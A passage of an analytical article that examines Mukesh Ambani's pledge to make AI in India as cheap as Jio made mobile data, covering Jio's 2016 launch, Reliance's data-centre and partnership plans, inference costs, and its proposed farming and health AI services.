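# Mukesh Ambani's case that Jio will make AI affordable in India as it did mobile data

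## Jio's 2016 price cut and the argument Ambani draws from it

At the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, the industrialist Mukesh Ambani promised that his telecom company, Jio, would reduce the cost of intelligence "as dramatically as we did the cost of data". The trade magazine tele.net printed the clearest text of that sentence in *Mukesh Ambani, Chairman and Managing Director, Reliance Industries Limited*. dig.watch's transcript of the whole speech, *Keynote-Mukesh Dhirubhai Ambani* (2026), garbles the sentence, but Business Today's *Jio will reduce the cost of AI* (2026) reported the same pledge on the day.

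Ambani has run Reliance Industries, a conglomerate with businesses in oil, retail, telecoms and media, since 2002. The Economist's *Can Mukesh Ambani pull off his biggest gamble yet?* (2026) values Reliance at about $200 billion and ranks Jio, which opened to the public in September 2016, as the world's second-biggest mobile operator by number of users.

Ambani argues by analogy with mobile data, which was scarce and expensive in India ten years ago. Reliance spent heavily and gave its service away for months, and within about three years Indians were paying some of the lowest data prices in the world. Ambani holds that AI is now scarce and expensive, as data was then, and that Reliance can lower the price of AI in the same way. Whether that follows depends first on what happened in 2016, which was more complicated than the account he gives shareholders.

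### How the launch worked

In June 2010 Reliance paid Rs 48 billion for 95% of Infotel Broadband, the only company to have won broadband airwaves in all 22 of India's telecom regions at that year's auction. It then spent six years and about Rs 1.5 trillion ($22 billion) building a network from scratch.

Jio built its network for 4G alone, while its rivals also had to keep older 2G and 3G networks running. A phone call on a 4G-only network is carried as a small amount of data, so Jio could offer free calls at very little cost. The established operators earned around three-quarters of their revenue from calls, so they could match Jio's price only by giving up most of their income.

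Jio launched on 5 September 2016 with unlimited data, calls and text messages, free until the end of December, and later extended the free period to 31 March 2017. It signed up 16 million subscribers in the first month and passed 100 million on 22 February 2017, while the service was still free. It also offered live television, films, music and cloud storage at little or no charge, which gave people who had never used much data a reason to start.

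Jio's network was 4G-only, so people with 2G phones couldn't use it. Reliance therefore sold phones too. Its LYF smartphones reached the group's own electronics shops in January 2016. The JioPhone, a keypad phone that could use 4G, followed in August 2017, and the JioBharat, priced at Rs 999, followed in July 2023.

All of this lost money for a long time, and Reliance could afford the losses because of its oil business. The Economist notes that a decade ago refining, petrochemicals and oil-and-gas production brought in nearly all of the group's operating profit. In the magazine's view, Ambani tends to enter a market by building first-rate infrastructure at great expense, subsidising customers, and absorbing losses for longer than his competitors can.

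### What happened to prices and use

Before Jio launched, a gigabyte of mobile data typically cost Rs 200 to Rs 300. When Jio began charging, its tariffs worked out at roughly Rs 10 to Rs 50 a gigabyte, a cut of between 75% and 97%. Bernstein, a broker cited by The Economist, estimates that Indian mobile-data prices fell by 95% between 2016 and 2019.

Mobile data use in India rose from about 200 million gigabytes a month before Jio to over 1 billion within six months of its launch. By 2019 Jio had more than 370 million subscribers. *Transcript- RIL AGM- 19 June 2026* (2026), the official record of Reliance Industries' latest shareholder meeting, gives 524 million users and 241 exabytes of traffic for the financial year to March 2026. That is about 20 billion gigabytes a month on one company's network, a hundred times what the whole country used before Jio launched.

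Data in India has stayed cheap by international standards. In Reliance Industries' *Chairman's Statement* (2024), Ambani said Jio's data prices were a quarter of the global average and a tenth of those in developed countries. TelecomTalk reports that he cited a price of 15 cents a gigabyte at an Nvidia summit the same year. These figures come from the company, but their order of magnitude is not in serious dispute.

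The price per gigabyte can fall much further than a customer's phone bill, because people use more data as it gets cheaper. Suppose a customer bought one gigabyte a month for Rs 250 in 2015, and now pays a little over Rs 200 a month for 42 gigabytes, the amount the average Jio user consumes. The price per gigabyte has fallen by 98%, but the bill has fallen by less than a fifth. That customer is far better off, since 42 gigabytes is enough for video lessons and films, while one gigabyte covered email and some browsing. But somebody who could not spare Rs 200 a month in 2015, and still cannot, has gained much less than the 98% fall suggests.

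### Rivals, regulators and later price rises

More than ten operators were competing when Jio arrived, but by 2019 only three main ones were left. Reliance Communications, run by Ambani's brother Anil, filed for bankruptcy, as did Aircel. Vodafone's Indian business merged with Idea Cellular. Bharti Airtel, the only large incumbent to survive more or less intact, absorbed the consumer mobile businesses of Tata and Telenor. Jio now has over 45% of the market.

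Airtel, one of the incumbents, complained to the Competition Commission of India that Jio's free service was predatory pricing, meaning a price set below cost to drive out rivals. The commission dismissed the case in June 2017 without a full investigation. Indian competition law forbids predatory pricing only by a dominant firm, and Jio, with under 7% of subscribers, did not qualify. The commission therefore never had to decide whether a price of zero was below cost. It also did not accept that the parent company's wealth made Jio dominant. This test clears almost any newcomer, however rich its owner, and Jio had ended the free service by the time it was large enough to fail it.

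The telecom regulator, TRAI, limits promotional offers to 90 days, but it let Jio's second free offer stand as a new promotion because its terms differed from the first. In April 2017 it told Jio to withdraw a third. The following year it changed its definition of predatory pricing in an order that rivals thought favoured Jio, and the telecom appeals tribunal struck down the central parts of that order in December 2018. In October 2016 TRAI had also recommended penalties of Rs 3,050 crore against the incumbents Airtel, Vodafone and Idea for denying Jio enough connections to their networks, which caused calls between Jio's customers and theirs to keep failing.

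With fewer competitors, prices began to rise. Jio had promised free calls for life, but from October 2019 until January 2021 it charged 6 paise a minute for calls to other networks, passing on a fee that operators then paid one another. Jio raised its general tariffs in December 2019 (by up to 40%), December 2021 (about 20%) and July 2024 (12% to 27%), and the other two operators raised theirs at about the same times. Jio's monthly average revenue per user (ARPU) rose from Rs 181.7 in the quarter before the 2024 increase to Rs 208.8 a year later.

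The price rises since December 2019 have reversed only a small part of the original cut. A plan that took the largest rise on every occasion would cost slightly more than twice what it did before then, and after a 95% fall, a doubling still leaves the price around 90% below its starting point. Sceptics are right that Jio attracted customers with low prices and then raised them, but wrong that the rises cancelled the original saving. Jio expects customers to pay still more, whether for the basic plan or for extras. In June 2026 Ambani's son Akash, who runs Jio, told shareholders that average revenue per user would "grow significantly" as the company sold premium 5G and bundles that include AI. On the day Jio's share sale opened in October, the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) reported him saying that earnings would not depend only on higher recharge prices, and pointing to home broadband, digital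 services and AI.

By Ambani's figures, about half a billion Indians, including small children, are still not online. He told the February summit that India had nearly 1 billion internet users, and he puts the population at 1.5 billion. The number offline is higher if he was counting subscriptions, since many Indians have two SIM cards. In 2024 he said that over 200 million people were still on 2G phones. GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, found that 37% of Indian women used mobile internet in 2023, compared with 53% of men. Ambani also said in February that there was no difference in quality between Delhi and the remotest village. Four months later Akash told shareholders that the Jio network could not reach some of the remotest villages, islands and border outposts, and proposed using satellites to serve them.

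### How much of it was Jio's doing

Data would have become cheaper in India without Jio. Airtel had sold 4G in some cities since 2012, smartphones were getting cheaper everywhere, and 4G carries a gigabyte at lower cost than 3G. Before Jio's launch, the average price of a gigabyte fell 16% in a year, from about Rs 269 in 2014 to Rs 226 in 2015, according to TRAI. At that pace, a gigabyte would have cost about Rs 134 in 2018, but it actually cost about Rs 12. The pace might have quickened as 4G spread, but even if prices had halved every year from 2015 onwards, the 2018 price would have been about Rs 28, more than twice what Indians paid.

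This exercise is crude, but it supports a fairly firm conclusion that the price was already falling before Jio, and that Jio brought it down years sooner and probably further than its rivals would have on their own. The incumbents had 4G but chose to charge high prices for it. That changed when Jio entered the market with no voice revenue to protect and a refining business to fund it.

Estimates of the wider economic benefit are much weaker. The Institute for Competitiveness, an Indian research body, calculated in 2018 that Jio's entry saved consumers Rs 60,000 crore a year and would raise India's GDP per head by 5.65%. The saving is a before-and-after figure, so it attributes the whole fall in prices to Jio, including the part that was already under way. The GDP figure is projected from wider internet use. It might be a reasonable guess at what the internet is worth to India, but it cannot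 isolate one company's contribution. In late 2016, two months after Jio's launch, the government also withdrew most of the country's banknotes overnight, which by itself greatly increased digital payments.

Ambani claims more for Jio than this evidence supports. In Reliance Industries' *Transcript- RIL AGM- 29 August 2025* (2025), he says Jio "laid the foundation" for Aadhaar, the national digital identity system, for the UPI payments network and for the Jan Dhan programme of basic bank accounts. All three are older than Jio's commercial service. Aadhaar issued its first numbers in 2010, Jan Dhan began in 2014, and UPI went live a few months before Jio did. The state and the banks laid the foundations for these systems, though cheap data surely helped people to use them, especially UPI.

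### The promise about AI, from 2023 to 2026

Ambani first made the comparison into a formal promise at Reliance's annual meeting on 28 August 2023. Lokmat Times' *Jio promises Artificial Intelligence to everyone, everywhere* quotes him on both promises. He said Jio had promised broadband to everyone, everywhere seven years earlier and had delivered, and added, "Today Jio promises AI to everyone, everywhere. And we shall deliver."

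A year later he told shareholders that Jio was on track to bring AI to every Indian "just as we did with broadband", and for the first time he set a specific goal for cost. According to Reliance Industries' text of the 2024 speech, the aim was "the world's lowest AI inferencing cost". Inference means running a trained model to answer a request, which uses computing power each time. This is Ambani's most testable statement on the subject, since countries could in principle be ranked by inference cost, though he gave no figure or date. He added that the models would be hosted in India and comply with Indian data rules.

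In August 2025 Ambani announced a new subsidiary, Reliance Intelligence, to carry out the promise. He said it would deliver "AI everywhere for every Indian", as Jio had done for digital services. He was more modest about cost than the year before, saying that a joint venture with Meta, the owner of Facebook, would "lower inference costs" but not mentioning a world record. He now called the hosting of models in India "sovereign hosting", and also described the AI that the venture would supply to businesses as "sovereign".

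By February 2026 Ambani was putting sovereignty first in his argument. "India cannot afford to rent intelligence," he said, and he introduced his pledge to cut its cost with the word "therefore". He backed the pledge with a plan to invest Rs 10 trillion over seven years, and described "Jio Intelligence" as the builder. He thus presented lower prices as a consequence of ownership, but the two are separate aims and can conflict, because renting from a foreign supplier is sometimes cheaper. The 2016 precedent does not support the link, since Jio brought down the price of data on a 4G radio network that it bought from Samsung.

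The February pledge is also very ambitious if taken literally. Making AI cheaper "as dramatically" as data would mean matching the twentyfold fall in price that Bernstein measured over three years. But Ambani gave no percentage or deadline, and did not specify whether he meant the price a developer pays for computing power, a business pays for a model, or a family pays for an assistant on its phone.

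At the annual meeting on 19 June 2026, someone other than Mukesh Ambani pledged that Reliance Intelligence would "disrupt AI economics", as Jio had done with the price of data, and make AI "dramatically more affordable" by the end of the decade. FinTech BizNews' *Reliance Intelligence Building AI Services In 22 Indian Languages* (2026) presents the text of the meeting as Ambani's complete speech, so anyone relying on that version would naturally attribute the deadline to him.

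Reliance Industries' own transcript does not label its speakers either, but the way they address each other shows who is speaking. Mukesh says that his son Akash will provide the details of the AI plan, and invites him to speak. The next speaker thanks the "respected Chairman" and goes through Jio's results, the AI plan and the deadline. The chairman returns only after some product demonstrations and a report on the media business, saying "Splendid, Akash." Outlook Business' *Reliance Intelligence to make AI dramatically more affordable in India by 2030* also attributes the pledge to Akash.

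Mukesh Ambani himself repeated the 2023 promise that day almost word for word, with Reliance Intelligence in place of Jio. The Pioneer's *Mukesh Ambani urges engineers to build Indian AI* (2026) attributes the promise to him. He called for AI that was "powerful, trusted, yet affordable", described "AI self-sufficiency" as a national mission, and said the objective of Reliance Intelligence was a profitable business. It seems fair to hold the group to the 2030 date, since the head of Jio gave it to shareholders at the chairman's invitation, but it would be wrong to attribute the date to Ambani.

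The same division of labour held when Jio Platforms, Jio's parent company, listed on the stock market on 28 October 2026. The shares opened at Rs 1,359, against an issue price of Rs 1,119. Thakur (2026), in *JIO લિસ્ટિંગ*, reports that Ambani's three children gave speeches on the group's legacy and Jio's journey. Akash was the one who talked about AI. According to Moneycontrol Hindi's *Jio Platforms Listing* (2026), he said Jio would now move beyond telecoms into AI, cloud computing, connected devices and satellite links.

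## How Reliance plans to make AI cheap, and how far the comparison holds

Ambani told the February summit that the biggest constraint on AI was the "scarcity and high cost of compute", meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. He proposed to build very large data centres, run them on Reliance's own green power, and put smaller computing sites throughout Jio's network. FinTech BizNews' *AI Is Akshaya Patra, RIL To Invest Rs10 Tn* (2026) carries the full speech.

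Ambani has a point about scarcity. The Indian government subsidises a national pool of AI chips because start-ups and universities struggled to afford them. But there is less evidence for his claim that talent was not the main constraint.

### The money and the Jamnagar site

Ambani's pledge of Rs 10 trillion over seven years averages Rs 1.43 trillion a year. Reliance's capital spending across all its businesses, including oil, shops and telecoms, was Rs 1.44 trillion in the year to March 2026, according to the text of the June meeting in FinTech BizNews. To meet the pledge, Reliance would therefore have to double its total investment or give AI nearly all of it.

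There was little sign of either by the autumn. In Reliance Industries' *Webcast & Transcript* (2026), the record of its results presentation on 30 October, the executive V Srikanth called capital spending "almost flat", and his colleague Anshuman Thakur said Jio's had started to taper. The spending may come later in the seven years, but Ambani gave no yearly schedule or breakdown of the sum. The Economist treats all of it as money for data centres.

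Jio's stock-market listing paid for very little of this. The company raised about Rs 302 billion and used Rs 275 billion of it to repay its telecom subsidiary's foreign loans early, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Jio Platforms reports 13.7% rise in Q2 FY27 profit* (2026).

The main site is at Jamnagar in Gujarat. Ambani said in February that over 120 megawatts of data-centre capacity, measured by the electricity it can draw, would come online there in the second half of 2026. In June his son Akash promised the first 120 megawatts by the end of the year, according to Business Today's *Reliance Intelligence is building a sovereign AI backbone in Jamnagar* (2026). That is about an eighth of a gigawatt, and Reliance eventually wants several gigawatts. With less than a month left in the year, it is unclear whether any of the promised capacity is running. Neither Srikanth's overview of the group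 nor Anshuman Thakur's overview of Jio mentioned the site on 30 October.

### What Google, Meta and Nvidia bring

Nvidia supplies chips. Akash said in June that Reliance was bringing an initial fleet of Nvidia's GB300 processors into operation. The Economist notes that the two companies agreed in September 2023 to build a model trained on Indian languages. When Akash described Reliance's partnerships almost three years later, the models he named were Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama.

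Google's part is the most visible to the public. Reliance Industries' *Reliance and Google Partner to Accelerate India's AI Revolution* (2025) describes an October 2025 deal that gives eligible Jio customers Google's AI Pro plan free for 18 months. The offer began with 18- to 25-year-olds on unlimited 5G plans. Reliance also agreed to widen access to Google's own AI chips in India and to sell Gemini Enterprise, a system for building and running AI agents, to Indian companies. Google Cloud is also a partner in the Jamnagar data centre, according to Outlook Money.

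Meta has two arrangements with Reliance. One is a joint venture, owned 70% by Reliance and 30% by Meta, that adapts Llama for Indian businesses. The partners announced an initial investment of Rs 8.55 billion, less than a thousandth of Ambani's Rs 10 trillion. Under the other, agreed in June 2026, Reliance will build a 168-megawatt data centre at Jamnagar within two years and lease capacity to Meta. According to the joint statement in The Pioneer's *RIL, Meta partner to develop 168 MW AI enabled data centre* (2026), the centre will serve Meta's "global infrastructure".

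That building is larger than the first phase of Reliance's own site, and it makes Reliance a landlord. Constantin (2026), in *Meta strikes its first India data-centre deal with Reliance*, attributes the deal to big technology companies' search for cheaper power and land. A reliable tenant helps pay for power lines, cooling and fibre that other buildings on the site can share, but the lease by itself doesn't lower the price of AI for anyone in India. Ambani says India cannot afford to rent intelligence, yet his plan involves a good deal of renting, since the assistant his customers now get free belongs to Google.

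### Why an answer costs more to supply than a gigabyte

Mobile networks get cheaper per gigabyte as people use them more. In the quarter to September 2026, the average Jio customer used 44.2 gigabytes a month, up from 38.7 a year earlier. Average revenue per user rose from Rs 211.4 to Rs 218.8 over the same period, with no increase in tariffs. Revenue per gigabyte therefore fell from about Rs 5.5 to Rs 5, though this is a rough estimate because the revenue includes home broadband. Jio's profit margin still widened, which was possible because most of its costs are fixed. Once the masts and fibre are in place, another gigabyte costs almost nothing to carry until the network fills up.

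Inference is different because every request occupies a chip and uses electricity. If requests double, the operator eventually needs about twice as many chips. Reliance has to buy those chips abroad, as it did its 4G equipment, but a radio network lasts many years and carries more and more traffic, while AI chips go out of date in perhaps five years. Dinesh Taluja, presenting the retail results on 30 October, said the fall in the rupee had made imported goods more expensive and the electronics industry was short of memory. Both problems also affect anyone buying AI servers.

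Ambani's supporters can fairly reply that data centres are mostly fixed cost too. An idle chip costs nearly as much as a busy one, so a company with cheap power and half a billion customers to keep its chips busy should be able to undercut others. To estimate roughly how much this could be worth, suppose a server costs $40,000 per chip and lasts five years, each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, and electricity costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. The hardware then costs $8,000 a year per chip and the electricity about $1,050.

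On these assumptions, free electricity would reduce the total cost by only 12%. Keeping the chips busy 80% of the time instead of 40% would cut the cost of each answer by nearly half. Together, the two would save about 56%, far less than the 95% fall in data prices. The rest of the reduction would have to come from better chips and more efficient models, which Reliance's competitors can also buy.

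Reliance's solar power is still useful. Ambani claims a surplus of up to 10 gigawatts of green power, easily enough for the first phase at Jamnagar. In many countries, getting a grid connection for a new data centre takes years. But solar panels produce nothing at night, so running chips around the clock on solar alone requires batteries, which add to the cost. Demand will probably dip at night too, because India has a single time zone. Reliance could fill those hours with work that isn't urgent, such as processing documents for companies.

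The third part of the plan, edge compute, means putting processors in or near the telecom network, close to users. Ambani says this will make AI "responsive, low-latency and affordable". It should help with speed, particularly in voice conversations. It is less clear how it would lower the cost of computing, because chips spread over many small sites are harder to keep busy than chips in one large building. The better argument is that inference at the edge of the network would bring advanced AI to affordable devices, as Akash said. A Rs 999 JioBharat phone certainly can't run a capable model itself.

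### What the free Google plan is worth

Reliance values the free Google plan at Rs 35,100 for 18 months, or Rs 1,950 a month. Business Standard's *Jio Platforms Q2 profit rises 13.7%* (2026) reports the latest monthly revenue per Jio user as Rs 218.8. At full price, the plan would cost about nine times what the average customer pays Jio for all its services. A 95% cut, like the one in mobile data, would lower the price to about Rs 98 a month, which would still add 45% to the average bill.

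The Rs 1,950 is a retail price and a poor guide to what the service costs to run. If all 542 million Jio customers took up the offer, its stated value would be about Rs 19 trillion, nearly double Ambani's investment plan, and Google is almost certainly not spending that much. The subscription also includes two terabytes of storage and video-making tools that many people would not miss. OpenAI launched a simpler subscription, ChatGPT Go, in India in August 2025 at Rs 399 a month. A 95 per cent cut would bring that down to about Rs 20, which could be included in the price of an ordinary recharge.

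Google's free period will not end for anyone until the end of April 2027, 18 months after the first users signed up on 30 October 2025. The announcement includes no price for the period after that, and no details of how Google and Reliance share the cost in the meantime. Jio gave its data away in 2016 and then charged far less than its rivals had. Google, which sets Gemini's price, has made no comparable commitment.

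### How far the chips would go

Akash told shareholders that the initial chips were equivalent to more than 75,000 H100s for inference, and that this could rise to over 200,000 once the first 120 megawatts were fully operational. The H100 is a 2022 Nvidia chip that the industry uses as a standard for comparing computing capacity. At 1.5 kilowatts each, 200,000 actual H100s would need around 300 megawatts, so the larger figure must reflect newer chips doing more work with the same power.

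Jio had 524 million users at the time of that meeting, so the smaller figure works out at one H100-equivalent for every 7,000 users, and the larger at one for every 2,600. One chip can serve many users at once. For a medium-sized open model, it is reasonable to assume that each H100-equivalent produces 1,000 tokens a second across all requests (a token is a fragment of text, about three-quarters of an English word). If it is busy half the time, it would produce 43 million tokens a day.

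| | 75,000 H100-equivalents | 200,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Jio users per H100-equivalent | about 7,000 | about 2,600 |
| Tokens per user per day | about 6,200 | about 16,500 |
| Answers of 500 tokens per user per day | 12 | 33 |
| Time between tasks of 100,000 tokens | 16 days | 6 days |

Twelve answers a day is more than most people would ask for, so even the initial fleet could give every Jio customer a basic text assistant. Many models use more tokens for Hindi or Tamil than for English, which would lower the number of answers, but probably not enough to change the conclusion.

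The last row is less encouraging because an AI agent working through a long research or programming job can easily use 100,000 tokens. The initial fleet could run about one such job per customer every two weeks. The largest models also produce fewer tokens per chip than the calculation assumes, and Reliance intends to serve businesses and governments with the same chips. The capacity it has announced so far would support simple AI for everybody or advanced AI for a minority.

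### Falling prices and rival offers

AI has been getting cheaper much faster than mobile data did, without help from Reliance. According to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell by more than 99%, from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. The research group Epoch AI estimated in March 2025 that the price of a given level of performance was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task.

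Basic AI use is already cheap. In September 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek cut its prices to 28 cents per million input tokens and 42 cents per million output tokens. At those rates, serving someone who asks 12 questions a day, each with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, would cost about Rs 17 a month.

Total spending on AI has still risen, because customers use more of it and move to stronger models. The New Indian Express' *Stellar Jio debut can't mask India's AI gaps* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, nearly 13 times as much as a year before. Indian phone bills similarly fell far less than the price of a gigabyte. Falling world prices will probably fulfil Ambani's promise without Reliance's help if he means the price of a fixed amount of AI. The promise is far harder to keep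 if he means the price of the best AI available at any given time, and Reliance has little control over that outcome.

Other companies offered free AI in India before Jio did. In July 2025 its rival Airtel offered all of its roughly 360 million customers a free year of the AI search service Perplexity Pro, a subscription it valued at Rs 17,000. OpenAI announced a free year of ChatGPT Go for Indian users in late October 2025, two days before the Reliance and Google deal, and opened it on 4 November. These companies are willing to pay to gain Indian users. In 2016 Jio had to force established mobile operators to lower their high prices, but AI has no such incumbents in India, at least in the consumer market.

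Jio's most distinctive contribution would be its reach. It bills more than half a billion people, sells very cheap phones, and can build AI into its network. At the June meeting it demonstrated an assistant that joins an ordinary phone call when somebody says "Hey Jio", with no app to download, and promised to launch it later in 2026. This could reach people who would never open ChatGPT. Companies that must keep their data in India would also benefit from more computing capacity there, although Google is also building a large data centre at Visakhapatnam, with Airtel as one of its partners.

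The free offers make Ambani's pledge hard to measure because there is no obvious starting price. Someone with a free Google plan, for example, already pays nothing. Neither the February speech nor the June plan gives a baseline, unit or target price.

### Profit, shareholders and software

Reliance plans to build a profitable AI business and to offer AI bundles that raise Jio's revenue per user. These plans can be consistent with its promise of cheaper AI, since Jio's revenue per user is now rising while its price per gigabyte falls. But they create a problem for people who cannot spend more than they already do, the people Ambani most needs to reach if AI is to be for everyone.

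An 8% annual return on Rs 10 trillion would be Rs 800 billion, or Rs 123 a month for each of Jio's 542 million customers. That is over half of what they pay today, not counting the cost of replacing worn-out chips. Companies, governments and tenants such as Meta would pay much of it, but Reliance will still need either many paying business customers or a willingness to wait a long time for its return.

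Its shareholders have been patient before. The Economist calculates that the group has earned less than 8% a year on its capital over the past decade, well below its cost of capital. Jio's new shareholders may expect more. At the end of its first day of trading, the company was worth over Rs 13 trillion, about 39 times its annualized profit for the latest quarter, and Srikanth told analysts he saw growth in the high teens. EconoTimes' *Jio Platforms' Oct. 30 Results Put Subscriber and ARPU Growth in Focus* (2026) mentions analysts' forecast that Jio will raise tariffs by 15% in March 2027, but Jio has not announced an increase. The increase would come a month before the first free Google plans expire.

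The way Reliance has divided the work may protect Jio's shareholders from some of the cost. Outlook Money quotes Anshuman Thakur, Jio's head of strategy, as saying that Reliance Intelligence will invest in the infrastructure and sell its products through Jio. Losses on data centres would then fall mainly on the parent company, which can afford them for now. Its operating profit from oil and chemicals rose by nearly 70% to a record in the quarter to September, although The Economist had worried in May that the surge in oil prices caused by the war in Iran would hurt its refineries.

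The magazine's other doubt, whether Reliance can be more than a builder of infrastructure, has held up better. It notes that the group opened thousands of shops quickly but has had less success with shopping apps, and that its streaming service owes its size to a merger with Disney's Hotstar. It also quotes a venture capitalist in Bangalore who expects Reliance to struggle to attract top developers, and suggests that hierarchical management may suit refineries better than software. Ambani's diagnosis looks weakest here, because money for compute does not solve a shortage of people who can make good products with it.

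The October results contain evidence for both sides. Reliance's online grocery sales grew 42% in a year, so it is evidently improving at apps. But retail profit fell 24% while the company paid for the expansion, and Taluja conceded that it was a challenger in some online businesses because it had started late. Jio's engineers have built their own 5G software and a wireless home broadband system with 15.1 million connections, which are real technical achievements but still network engineering. Reliance's media business used OpenAI's ChatGPT for the new feature that lets viewers find programmes on JioHotstar by conversation.

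## The promised gains in farming, health, education and jobs

Ambani told the February summit that AI, "if wisely used", could bring "an era of super-abundance". He said a world without poverty was now within reach, and compared AI to the Akshaya Patra, a vessel in the Mahabharata that never runs out of food. He did not say when this would happen or explain how the abundance would reach the poor, beyond listing AI products for farmers, patients and students.

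These products supply information and advice, so they can reduce poverty only to the extent that a lack of information causes it. In the government's 2018–19 survey of farm households, the average family earned Rs 10,218 a month, only Rs 3,798 of it from crops. As a rough estimate, if better advice raised crop income by 10%, the family would gain about Rs 380 a month. That is more than the average Jio user's monthly bill, but it is less than 4% of the family's income and would not make its life abundant. Across India's 93 million farm households, the gain would total over Rs 400 billion a year.

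### What Jio has released so far

Ambani has promised most of this before. In August 2024 he told shareholders that AI could help doctors diagnose diseases, give farmers useful advice and let students learn at their own pace, Businessworld reported. At the same meeting he announced a "Jio AI Doctor" (India TV, 2024). By February 2026 he had new product names and said Jio had "already started" work on the applications.

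Four months later the names changed again, when Akash Ambani presented JioKrishiIQ, JioHealthIQ and JioLearnIQ to shareholders. He described each in one sentence, with no prices, launch dates or user numbers. He did not explain how they related to the February products, but they are probably the same projects, since their purposes are so similar. Sha (2026) reports in *Jio Announces AI Call Agent and MyJio AI Advisor at Reliance AGM* that they will go live in phases from late 2026.

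| Field | Name in February 2026 | Name in June 2026 | What Jio has shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | JioKrishi | JioKrishiIQ | An older app and field sensors |
| Health | Jio ArogyaAI | JioHealthIQ | A demonstration clinic |
| Education | JioShikshak | JioLearnIQ | A classroom system in a few schools |

In early December there was still no sign that any of the three had launched or that any results had been published. *Jio Showcases India’s AI and Telecom Innovations at India Mobile Congress 2026* (Chundawat, 2026) describes Jio's exhibits at the industry's October trade fair and mentions none of them, though the exhibits included a "Jio Education Stack" for schools. In the short version of its draft prospectus, Jio Platforms listed "AI assistants" among its consumer products but no farming, health or school service. A summary may well leave out small products, but the three are evidently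 not yet a significant part of the business.

### Farming

Ambani said JioKrishi would turn satellite images and weather data into simple spoken advice for 140 million farmers. Jio has used the name for some time. Gizbot's *Reliance Jio Krishi App For Farmers To Help Make Data-Driven Decisions* describes a trial version of an app into which farmers typed crop and land details. Another version used field sensors and covered 50,000 acres, according to BharatNet's *JioKrishi and JioGauSamriddhi Transforming Farming Practices in India*. That is about one in every 7,000 acres sown in India.

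The best evidence for this kind of product comes from monsoon forecasts. Researchers in the southern state of Telangana randomly divided 250 villages into three groups. One received a forecast of when the monsoon would arrive, one was offered insurance, and one got neither. J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India* explains that the forecast came about 40 days ahead, early enough for farmers to change what they planted. Tested against the previous 50 years, it was right about 73% of the time.

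Farmers who learned from the forecast that the season would be longer than they expected planted more land, added new crops and spent 34% more before the harvest, according to the Innovation Commission's evidence review, *Weather Forecasts* (2025). *Long-Range Forecasts As Climate Adaptation*, the research paper on the trial, reports that those who got bad news cut back on land and some inputs. Cutting back is useful too, since it keeps a poor family from putting money into a bad year.

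Other kinds of advice have had smaller effects. The Innovation Commission notes that farmers in Maharashtra who received weather and market information by text message did not change their behaviour. *Realizing the potential of digital development* (Fabregas, Kremer and Schilbach, 2019) pooled trials of digital farm advice from several countries and found that it raised yields by about 4%. AI might do better by tailoring advice to each farm, but for now the 10% gain assumed above looks generous.

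AI weather forecasts have already reached Indian farmers without Jio. In 2025 the agriculture ministry sent them to 38 million farmers in 13 states, according to Precision Development (2025), a non-profit that helped write the messages. The forecasts correctly predicted a stall of about 20 days in the monsoon after it reached southern India, which conventional forecasts missed. About a quarter of farmers in a survey reported by Human Progress said they had changed their plans. People tend to overstate such changes to interviewers, so the more useful evidence should come from the state of Odisha, where Precision Development compared randomly chosen areas with and without the forecasts.

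Several free services also advise farmers. The Hitavada's *AI Farmer* reports over a million downloads of the Maharashtra government's app, and Rural Voice's *Digital Green's AI Farming Assistant Crosses 10 Lakh Users* reports a million users for FarmerChat, run by a non-profit. The national government's chatbot, Kisan e-Mitra, takes over 8,000 questions a day, according to TelecomTalk's *Indian Government Deploys AI Technologies to Boost Farm Productivity and Support Farmers* (2025). At that rate, answering one question from each of Ambani's 140 million farmers would take about 48 years.

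Farm advice is already free and most farmers still don't use it, which seriously weakens the comparison with 2016. Mobile data was expensive then, so a much lower price made a big difference. Jio could help by bringing the advice service to far more people, but making it cheaper cannot achieve much.

It would also have to answer the questions farmers ask. About 30% of the questions put to FarmerChat are about pests and diseases, 15% about seeds and 10% about fertilisers, according to ISDM, an Indian management school. Satellite and weather data help with some of these questions, but identifying an insect usually takes a photograph or a good description.

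Good advice often costs money to follow. The Telangana farmers who spent 34% more had to find or borrow the money, and they would have lost it if the forecast had been wrong. Gregory Lane, one of the researchers, told The Hans India that better forecasts led directly to better investments, and the same article recommends combining forecasts with insurance. Reliance's charity, the Reliance Foundation, seems to recognise that software is not enough. It is introducing a chatbot for rice growers in Odisha through its existing field teams, and its partner IRRI, the international rice research institute, says 88 staff have trained to use it.

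### Health

Jio ArogyaAI is supposed to give "first medical guidance in under five minutes", in local languages and on any phone. Speed is the easiest part to deliver, since any chatbot can answer within five minutes. Ambani did not say how often the guidance would be right.

The version that Jio exhibited at the summit needs more equipment than a phone. Asianet Newsable's *Reliance Jio’s Aarogya AI Clinic* describes a booth where a "smart mirror" examines the patient's eyes and skin while a voice assistant asks about symptoms. The system then assesses how urgent the case is and recommends a specialist if necessary. At a free pilot clinic on Reliance's corporate campus near Mumbai, Jio Clinic offers AI-powered care along with consultations with human doctors.

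The results of medical AI depend greatly on whether a doctor is involved. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Kenya, where some clinicians had an AI tool that checked their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the cases and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. However, patients did not report significantly better recoveries, and OpenAI, which supplied the model, took part in the research.

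Patients using AI by themselves have done much worse. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what was wrong and where they should go for help. The AI models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when the researchers gave them the full description. People using the same models identified one in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than a control group who used whatever they normally would. The main problem was how people and models communicated, rather than the models' medical knowledge. People left out important details, or failed to pick the right answer from several that the model suggested. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones are probably better at asking questions.

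As Ambani described it, ArogyaAI is a phone service for patients, which makes it closer to the British experiment. The campus clinic has better evidence behind it because it is closer to the Kenyan experiment, but it needs doctors, so it is much harder to offer to everybody.
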